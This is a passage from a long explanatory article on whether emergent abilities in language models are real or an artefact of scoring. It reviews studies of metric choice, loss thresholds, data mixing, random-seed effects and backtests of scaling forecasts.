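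Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that some jumps remained even under scores that give credit for partly matching text. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer, that several of those scores are strict too. BLEU, the translation score, multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so the whole score is zero if any share is zero. In one common implementation, even a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, a score for summaries, dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent.

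The chance that at least one curve will show a jump by luck alone also grows with the number of curves. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes around 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues give the total as about a million).

### Making jumps in vision models

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models by changing only how the models were scored. Image models suited this test because researchers had not reported sudden abilities in them.

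Schaeffer and colleagues first trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as network size increased. They then defined a new score, the share of images whose error is below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as size increased.

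"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports an experiment in which transformers, the kind of network behind language models, were trained to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. When a network got credit only if it classified every character in a sequence of up to five correctly, the curve looked like a published jump on MMLU. An older type of network gave a similar result on handwritten digits.

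These experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth progress look like a jump. They can't show that scoring caused the jumps in language models, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the cutoffs and sequence lengths to produce the effect. The makers of the published tests mostly used standard scoring rules, which they had chosen for other reasons.

### Back to two-digit addition

GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition is a harder case for this explanation than the tasks Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither a wide gap between model sizes nor a shortage of questions can account for it. The published data contain only exact-match scores, but we can use them to estimate the accuracy per digit. If an answer consists of three independent digits, that accuracy is the cube root of the score.

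| Parameters | Whole answer right (percent) | Implied accuracy per digit (percent) | Gain per digit, in points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 27 | |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 34 | 16 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 33 | −5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 36 | 12 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 49 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 82 | 115 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 100 | 16 |

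Partial credit makes the jump much less abrupt but does not produce a smooth curve. The six smallest models no longer look flat, since accuracy per digit rises from 27 to 49 percent across them, or 13 points per tenfold increase in size. It then rises by 33 points in a single doubling, about nine times as fast. In the original scores, the rise over that doubling was 26 times as fast as the earlier average.

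The calculation probably gives partial credit too much weight. Only about half of all sums of two numbers below 100 have three digits, and nearly all the rest have two. Treating every answer as two digits long gives 34 percent at 6.7 billion parameters and 75 percent at 13 billion, a larger jump than when every answer is treated as three digits long.

GPT-3 also may not write these answers digit by digit. According to *Integer tokenization is insane*, the tokenizer it appears to share with GPT-2 has a separate token for every whole number up to 521. The largest possible sum here is 198, so any answer would be a single token. In that case k is 1, and the exact-match score is already a score per token. The three-digit calculation would better suit later models that split numbers into single digits, among which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists PaLM and the first two generations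 of Llama.

If exact match equals e^(−k × loss), the logarithm of the score is proportional to the loss, and the number of tokens, k, cancels out when comparing two models. By this calculation, the loss on the answers fell by 46 percent between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase in size. It then fell by 72 percent as the size roughly doubled to 13 billion. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the parameters lowers the general loss by only 5 percent. Compounding alone therefore cannot explain the jump, whatever the number of tokens.

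A threshold might still explain the jump if the probabilities of the right answers had been rising for some time before those answers became the model's most likely ones. But about 44 percent of the sums would have had to cross the threshold within one doubling of model size. That would make sense if the sums depend on a shared method that the model was getting better at, which is close to Finnveden's explanation for why the arithmetic curve is so steep.

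The weakest assumption in the per-digit calculation is that errors are independent. Suppose a model adds each column perfectly but never carries from the units to the tens. It would get 55 percent of the sums right, and its mistakes would all come from the same cause. (The 13-billion-parameter model's 55.5 percent is probably a coincidence, because it scored 73 percent when it saw one example instead of fifty.)

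Singh and Strouse found an extreme case of dependent errors in GPT-3.5, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. When they asked it to add numbers of seven to nine digits, it got only about 8 percent of the sums right if the answer was longer than either number. In its wrong answers, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. If only the fourth digit of an eight-digit answer were ever wrong, the model would get 89 percent of digits right on average. With independent errors, that per-digit accuracy would produce correct answers to 38 percent of the sums. Using commas to group the digits from the right raised accuracy on a mixed set of sums from 75.6 to 97.8 percent.

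Without the independence assumption, GPT-3's published scores for three-digit answers are consistent with a per-digit accuracy anywhere from 12 to 71 percent at 6.7 billion parameters and from 55 to 85 percent at 13 billion. These ranges overlap, so in principle per-digit accuracy may not have risen at all between the two sizes. That would require the smaller model's wrong answers to have mostly one wrong digit each and the larger model's to have almost every digit wrong, which seems unlikely. The wrong answers would show whether this happened, but OpenAI published only the scores.

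### How strong the claim was

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". When they presented the paper later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. In the later one, they also accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

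Schaeffer's public statements were less careful. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer says the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The article concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence, and quotes Schaeffer as saying "we should be able to see it coming". The paper doesn't support this. A smooth score helps people anticipate an ability only if they have thought to measure it and can tell from the score what the model will be able to do.

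Later summaries sometimes overstate the result in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but it also describes the underlying scores as following a predictable power law. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed this for their illustration and did not measure it on each task.

### Wei's reply

Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 survey, answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer score but argues that the jumps still matter. He points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants the answer 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thinks giving it partial credit is not very useful and that any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to raise whatever score a benchmark uses, so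 Wei thinks the score should measure what people care about.

A modest improvement per step can determine whether a model is useful for a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would finish the task 0.5 percent of the time, while one at 97 percent would finish it 22 percent of the time. Only the second model is of any use for the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the debate is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task, and not only about the score's mathematical form.

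It doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, however, because their claim is about what causes the jump. A jump can matter a great deal to users even if steady progress produces it. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the best way to score depends on what people want, and that they knew of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds. The cause of the jump matters to forecasters because steady progress on each step might give some warning before the model can finish the task.

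Wei agrees that a smooth score would be very valuable if it predicted the strict one, but as of 2023 had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Wei and colleagues could not predict from the survey's loss measurements when accuracy would rise. To do so, they would have needed to extrapolate the loss to a larger model and convert it into an accuracy, with a known margin of error.

Wei also rejects the objection that jumps would disappear if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. Even if the curve were continuous, the small models' scores would be flat, and extending a flat line would not predict the later rise. Wei notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while some abilities are hard to predict even from a model with half the compute. Schaeffer and colleagues' tests with more questions partly weaken this argument,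 because they showed that some of those flat lines were not really flat.

Finally, Wei argues that finding smooth curves on some tasks does not show that every task would have one. In the survey's test of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve itself has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports a bend on MMLU that remains under the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained to add still fell into separate clusters when scored by a continuous counterpart to exact match, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

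## Sharp changes that remain under smooth scores

If a strict marking rule creates a jump, a smoother score should show models improving before the jump. GPT-3's results on four-digit addition fitted that prediction. Three later groups of researchers found sharp changes that remain under smooth scores, in exam questions, memorised facts and very long sums. Each result is good evidence that scoring is not the only cause, but each can still be explained without assuming that large models gain abilities suddenly.

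### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues asked whether a model's test scores depend on its size or only on its pre-training loss, the average loss on the text it learns from. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and a 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens of the same text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, and gave it 12 tests. They also trained 28 smaller runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens.

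The checkpoints of all three large models fell on a single curve for each test when scores were plotted against loss. A smaller model trained longer scored about the same as a larger model trained for less time if their losses were equal, as Finnveden had assumed in 2020. The same scores split into separate curves on most tests when plotted against training compute.

Scores on eight of the tests, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, rose from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The 28 smaller runs, which each used at most about 9 × 10²¹ operations, stayed close to chance on all four.

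Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability by loss instead of size. With chance set to 0, the score is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. This describes a bend more than a jump, because the score climbs gradually once the loss is below η.

The model size needed to reach a loss threshold depends on the amount of training text. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model needs about 2.5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 when trained on 300 billion tokens, but only about 0.8 billion when trained on 3 trillion. (Du and colleagues measured loss on different text with a different tokenizer, so these sizes are only an illustration.) This helps explain how LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters.

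### The exam questions under smooth scores

To test whether scoring caused the jumps, Du and colleagues re-scored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both measures changed slope at about the same loss as accuracy did.

Before the threshold, the Brier score improved but never got better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

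Du and colleagues use this point to question the re-scored LaMDA results in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, where jumps in accuracy had disappeared under the Brier score. The four tasks had two, two, four and five options. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, guessing with equal probabilities would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly by becoming less overconfident, not by getting better at the tasks. Du and colleagues are guessing that the scores were divided, because one of the published scores looks too low otherwise, but even if they are wrong, a smooth score should be compared with chance, just as accuracy is.

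The main doubt about the MMLU result is that it may depend on the answer format. A model that knows the answer but can't yet match it to the right letter may give all four letters similar probabilities. A smooth score doesn't fix this, because it is still computed from the letters' probabilities. OLMo-7B's early cloze scores show that this problem occurs in practice.

Two of the other tests count against this explanation without ruling it out. RACE, a reading test, has multiple-choice prompts similar to MMLU's, yet its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues attribute this to RACE being easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer. GSM8K has no answer letters to learn, yet its scores bent at the same loss as MMLU's. But GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer after several steps of working, so small errors could multiply and keep the score near zero, and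 Du and colleagues report no smooth score for it. The format could explain the bend on MMLU and strict marking the one on GSM8K, but it would then be odd for both to occur at a loss of 2.2.

An average score can also stay flat while scores on some questions rise and others fall. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Wu and Lo (2024), who sorted MMLU questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell before they rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two trends cancelled out. If the same thing happened in Du and colleagues' models, scores on the easy and hard questions were changing during the flat stretch, even though the average of a smooth score stayed level.

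### Does the threshold make the change predictable?

If the threshold is at the same loss for every model size, a developer can find it with a small model. According to Du and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the same curve, and it took about 2.7 × 10²² operations to train, roughly an eighteenth of what the 32-billion-parameter model took. A developer could train a small model for a long time, note the loss at which its MMLU score starts to rise, and use a loss formula to estimate when a larger model will reach that loss.

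This works only for abilities that some model has already begun to show. A score that is flat down to a loss of 2.3 is equally consistent with a threshold at 2.2, one at 1.8, or none at all. Du and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot reveal every ability, and they don't claim that further thresholds exist.

The number 2.2 is also specific to one training recipe, and a change in the training text can break the link between loss and score. Berti and colleagues describe an example from Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training Llama 2 7B to teach it other languages. For each language, they trained one version on only the new language and another on the same language mixed with 20 percent English. The two versions ended with almost identical loss on new text in that language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven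 points. In Basque, the mixed version's score rose eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's score never rose sharply. Without English, the model had quickly lost its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and this could not be seen in its loss on Basque text.

### Facts that a model ignores until it is large enough

Why would a model learn nothing about a subject for a long time and then start? Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, suggest that it has limited room and better uses for it. (This is a different group from Gu and colleagues of OLMES.)

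They created biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. The facts are all of the same kind and equally common, so it is easy to count how many a model has learned. A fact counts as learned if the model completes a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

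In the first experiment, Gu and colleagues trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, with 320,000 biographies making up 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the text. At every ratio, accuracy stayed near zero up to some model size and then rose quickly to above 60 percent. When biographies made up a larger share of the text, smaller models could learn them.

They then kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the mixture. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs that differ only in random seed, the number that sets a model's random starting point.

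| Biographies' share of the text | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 25 percent | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 30 percent | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 35 percent | 27.5 | 2.8 |
| 40 percent | 40.4 | 3.1 |
| 45 percent | 58.1 | 3.1 |

For these small models, the change is again more of a bend than a jump. Accuracy is flat until biographies make up 25 percent of the text, and from 30 percent on it rises about 17 points for every additional five percentage points of biographies. The change was sharper for the 410-million-parameter models, which had 1.28 million biographies to learn. Their accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30 percent of the text and 80 percent when they made up 40 percent, and no mixtures in between were tested.

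Gu and colleagues found the transition in validation loss, which has no cutoff, as well as in exact match, which could exaggerate such a change. Too little training does not explain the transition. When they extended training to 512 billion tokens for a 70-million-parameter model with 20 percent biographies in its data, its accuracy was still near zero, even though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

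### Room for facts and room for everything else

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with a budget. Suppose a model can store M bits of information and training finds the best way to use them. Loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/M^α, so each extra bit spent on web text helps less than the one before. The gain from one more bit is αA/M^(α+1), and it counts in proportion to the share of web text in the mixture, 1 − r. A bit spent on biographies always earns the same, because all the facts are equally common. Its value is r × p, where r is the biographies' share of the mixture and p is how often any one fact comes up within them. Learning biographies is worthwhile only when

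r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

The left side does not depend on model size, while the right side shrinks as the model grows. A small model should therefore use all its capacity for web text, even if it has enough room for the biographies. Once the two sides are equal, every additional bit should go to biographies until the model has stored them all. This takes as much extra capacity as the facts contain, so the change is not a true step. If that amount is small compared with what the model already stores, the rise is steep on a logarithmic axis.

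This explanation of the jump has little to do with scoring. If it is correct, the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact should fall in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). To test this, the researchers trained models on 10,000 biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others, and found the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80 percent. The measured exponent was 1.152, compared with the 1.283 implied by the loss curve on web text. A model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer if the exponent is 1.152, or 19 times rarer if it is 1.283.

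A more surprising prediction is that a model may learn more if developers remove some of the facts, because each remaining fact then appears more often. Gu and colleagues tested this with 410-million-parameter models that had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy to 23.5 percent, keeping half raised it to 37.5 percent, and keeping 56 percent raised it to 39.8 percent. Accuracy fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5 percent. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, so it probably did not produce this pattern.

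The effect extends beyond memorising. When the researchers mixed in exercises on finding the slope of a line through two points, accuracy showed similar thresholds. A model that scored 60 percent on these exercises had been trained on less than 5 percent of the possible questions, so it must have learned a method.

The argument is weakest when extended from invented biographies to ordinary text. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so each has its own threshold, and Gu and colleagues expect the transitions to be less visible in a mixed collection. A trivia score averaged over many such facts would rise gradually, which may be why GPT-3's TriviaQA scores rose so evenly.

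Some evidence suggests that the frequency rule also holds outside the laboratory. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models reliably knew facts about less popular subjects than smaller ones did. Wikipedia page views served as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training text. The relation was roughly a power law, though its slope differed between families. It gives only a rough estimate of a model's size. Gu and colleagues used a version of it to infer GPT-4's size from the facts it knows, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

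A developer can in principle predict a threshold of this kind if they know how common the relevant material is and how fast the loss on everything else is falling. This is feasible for a list of facts, but not for an ability such as writing a persuasive lie, because nobody knows which material to count.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most published score curves have one trained model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained 250 small transformers per size to count and 200 per size to add, each with a different random seed. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, with markers to help align the digits and answers written in reverse digit order.

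At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and scored high, while others of the same size, trained on the same data, scored close to zero, and few scored in between. The share of addition models that scored above 20 percent rose gradually with size, as did the average score of the models above that threshold, but the most common score jumped from low to high at one size.

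Suppose every run scores either 0 or 100, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes. The scores can still jump from one size to the next.

| Model size | Chance of success, and average over many runs | Most common score | One possible ladder | Another possible ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 percent | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 45 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
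| 4 | 70 percent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 (largest) | 90 percent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A researcher who trains one model per size has a 59 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 100, at a size that depends on chance. In another 39 percent of cases, the score drops back to 0 at some larger size. The gradual rise in the second column appears only when many runs are averaged. At sizes where a run is about equally likely to score 0 or 100, an average over five runs would have a standard error of about 22 points, and reducing that to 5 points would take 100 runs.

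On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped with size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another. Each curve connects separate models rather than following one model as it grows, because the same seed gives unrelated starting points at different sizes.

The chance that a training run succeeded sometimes jumped as models grew. No addition model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in the experiment on width, with fewer than two attention heads (the parts that look up earlier tokens) per layer. At those sizes some runs suddenly did very well, although most still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. These thresholds were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model at each size would probably overestimate the minimum.

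The addition models still formed two groups when scored by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is a smooth score. Zhao and colleagues preferred this to the average loss per token because a single wrong digit in forty would barely raise the average. In the counting task, the failing group was more spread out. A smooth score can't split similar models into separate groups, so the models must have differed.

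### From toy sums to language models

It is less clear whether this carries over to large models. Training 200 copies of a frontier model would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters as a substitute. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

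When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near 0 percent and the other 25 percent or more. Since guessing earns 25 percent, the first group was failing to give valid answers rather than lacking knowledge. The larger model's runs all scored about 25 percent or better with the same mixture. Loss on the MMLU answers was also clustered, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001).

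The experiment therefore strengthens the suspicion about Du and colleagues' MMLU result. It shows a real, sharp change that remains under a smooth score and consists largely of learning how to answer. It also counts against the idea that loss determines scores, because the runs' general training loss formed one smooth group while their MMLU results did not. Near a threshold, two models with almost the same loss may score very differently.

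*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides similar evidence from the Pythia models, which have ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Certain abilities appeared sharply during training when a model learned the attention pattern the task needs, and the timing varied with the seed. These are ordinary language models trained from scratch, which answers part of the objection about toy tasks, but the largest has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3.

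Random seeds can't explain every sharp change. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the three runs with 40 percent biographies averaged 40.4 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 3.1. If some had scored near 0 and others near 80, the deviation would have been more than ten times as large. The biography runs may have agreed because they all had the same budget, whereas runs on long sums could end up with different methods. Zhao and colleagues saw the clearest case of competing methods in a grammar task, where small models had to turn statements into questions. At six layers, most runs moved the correct verb every time, while a few always moved the first verb and got every test sentence wrong.

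Averages over many models look much smoother. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Under Zhao and colleagues' account, the averages would look smooth even if individual runs jumped. But the leaderboard also mixes many training recipes, which would blur a threshold whatever its cause.

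### During one run and across sizes

The experiments above measure two kinds of sudden change. Du and colleagues followed models through training, while Gu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mostly compared finished models. A change can be sudden during training but gradual across finished models, or the reverse.

Suppose every model learns to add abruptly, over a few hundred training steps, and larger models do so earlier in training. The curve of scores across model sizes is flat if training lasts long enough for every model to learn, but has a jump if training stops when only the larger ones have learned. If the timing varies a lot between seeds, the average across many runs rises smoothly. An ability may also grow slowly during every run and still seem to jump across sizes because the tested sizes are far apart.

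*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found gradual progress during training on tasks where performance improved suddenly with model size. Du and colleagues object that the paper measured this progress only by the loss on correct options. Loss on incorrect options also fell, and the two losses separated only late in training, so the earlier fall may not mean that the models were getting better at the task.

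Some sudden changes within a run are easy to predict. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, they help the model put "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when they form:

updates needed = e^13.54 × B^(−0.47) × C^(−0.59)

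B is the number of text samples per update and C is the length of each sample in tokens. Doubling B cuts the number of updates by 28 percent. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.97, and the standard deviation of the timing across seeds was at most about 16 percent. So researchers can predict a sharp change if they have observed it often enough to fit a curve.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch abruptly between ways of generalising during training, sometimes back and forth. The switches still appear under a smooth score, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, so a developer who watches only standard benchmarks would miss the switches. When an ability fluctuates like this, the finished model's score depends partly on when training stopped.

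The loss curve may not show such a change either. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare one character at a time. Counts of correct and incorrect words showed a point where its output changed from fragments to words, but the loss had no visible break there. This is one result from a tiny model, but it is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' early warning that a smooth loss can hide large changes in what a model does.

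### Why a curve may not be enough

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think the shape of a score curve cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. They require the model to have reorganised internally, which need not happen abruptly. An abrupt rise in scores does not prove that this reorganisation took place, because a program missing only its last instruction can fail completely until someone adds it.

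Du and colleagues' bend and Zhao and colleagues' clusters don't meet that standard, because both come from scores. The attention patterns in the Pythia models are closer to the right kind of evidence, because they connect a sharp rise to a specific change inside the network. But this dispute is about terminology. Even without knowing what the network does internally, a forecaster can use a reliable score curve to predict whether the next model will be able to do something.

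## Testing which curves predict the scores of larger models

A curve that fits known scores may still fail to predict the next model's score. Researchers check this with backtests, in which they fit a curve to smaller or earlier models and compare its predictions with the measured scores of larger or later ones. In an early backtest, Finnveden checked the GPT-3 curves against very few new models (PaLM and GPT-4). Later backtests use many more, and the reported errors in several are only two to six percentage points. However, some of them involve a much easier task than predicting a larger model's scores.

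### Does one gain predict the next?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a LessWrong post from May 2022, tests whether tasks that improve quickly at one step in model size also improve quickly at the next, as would be expected if some tasks are easier to improve on than others. Using published scores for individual BIG-Bench tasks, it compares the gain from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter version with the gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter version. The gains were uncorrelated. The result was the same for MMLU's subjects and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4 percent of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

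The author rejected noise as an explanation. If the middle model scores too high by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small, so noise should make the correlation negative. Real differences between tasks should make it positive, and the author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out every time.

On MMLU, though, noise could produce almost the same result without any cancelling. Commenters pointed out that many of the 57 subjects have only about 100 questions and that the smaller models were close to guessing. A guesser's score on 100 four-option questions has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the first gain would be almost pure noise. If the true second gains have a standard deviation of, say, 15 points across subjects, the expected correlation is −0.19. With 57 subjects, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so −0.19 is hard to tell apart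 from zero.

Other commenters argued that logistic curves would produce the same pattern if each task's score started to rise at a different model size. In the invented example below, nine tasks follow equally steep logistic curves (k = 3) from 0 to 100 percent, with midpoints spread evenly along the logarithmic axis. Gains are calculated before rounding.

| Midpoint of the curve (parameters) | Score at 1 billion | Score at 10 billion | Score at 100 billion | First gain | Second gain |
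|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 320 million | 82 | 99 | 100 | 17 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 95 | 100 | 45 | 4 |
| 3.2 billion | 18 | 82 | 99 | 64 | 17 |
| 10 billion | 5 | 50 | 95 | 45 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 1 | 18 | 82 | 17 | 64 |
| 100 billion | 0 | 5 | 50 | 4 | 45 |
| 320 billion | 0 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The correlation between the two gains is 0.07, so the first gain explains less than half a percent of the variation in the second. The example has no randomness, though, so someone who knew the shape of the curves could calculate every score at 100 billion parameters from the exact score at 10 billion.

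The author answered this by converting each score to its logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), which turns a logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent into a straight line on a logarithmic size axis. If some tasks have steeper lines than others, they should gain more at both steps, and the correlation between the two gains should be positive. For Gopher's scores, it was still zero. This is only weak evidence that not every task follows a logistic curve, because no conversion can recover a trend from the scores of models that are guessing.

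The post gives good reason not to extrapolate from a task's most recent gain. It provides much less evidence about curves fitted to many models, because it compares at most three sizes at a time.

### Thirty-six model sizes

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It estimates each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converts that loss to "scaled compute", the least compute that could reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, but a better-balanced model could reach the same loss with about half as many.

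Owen then fitted logistic curves relating benchmark scores to scaled compute, leaving out the models with the most compute, and used the curves to predict those models' scores. For average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, the mean error was 6 percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in compute, and larger across greater increases.

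A prediction with an error of 6 points is useful but not very precise. Denain reports gains of 12 to 17 points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems, so on tests like those an error of 6 points would be a third to a half of the change being predicted.

Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than aggregate scores, partly because jumps at different model sizes average out in an aggregate, as they did across GPT-3's tests. Owen's curves predicted scores on more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks with an error below 10 percent, but some errors were far larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. The predictions still beat chance and a baseline that used each task's average score.

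The method also needs some models whose scores have already begun to rise. A curve fitted only to low-scoring models can't predict where scores will start to rise steeply.

### Tasks without a simple trend

How many tasks follow a simple curve at all? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. The trend they looked for was

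score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on a separate body of text, called the validation text, and a, b and c are constants for each task. If the formula holds, the scores form a straight line when plotted against e^(cL), and a straight line is easy to extend.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted it well. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed along an S-curve.

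The 39 percent is not the share of predictable tasks, because Lourie and colleagues counted tasks with an S-curve as irregular, although a logistic curve describes them well once scores have started to rise. Lourie and colleagues also sorted tasks by the shape of their curves and did not measure how far predictions missed, so their figure doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

A task's category can also depend on the experiment. Ten of the tasks appear in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), which used somewhat different models, prompts and answer options. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses. Testing a wider range of models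 would probably move some tasks out of the "no trend" group, but a clean trend in one developer's models may not hold for another's.

Even the choice of validation text can affect how models compare. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another collection, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

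### From parameter count to a capability scale

Forecasters kept changing the horizontal axis because of these problems. Finnveden had already replaced parameter count with loss to allow for differences in training text. Raw training compute also overstates the performance of models trained far beyond the most efficient point, often to make a small model that is cheap to run. Loss, or scaled compute, corrects for this, but developers of leading models often don't publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it.

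A capability scale doesn't require those numbers. Researchers use a model's results on many tests to estimate its capability as a single number, then use that number to predict its score on another test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared two such scales on 38 models and six benchmarks. One, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

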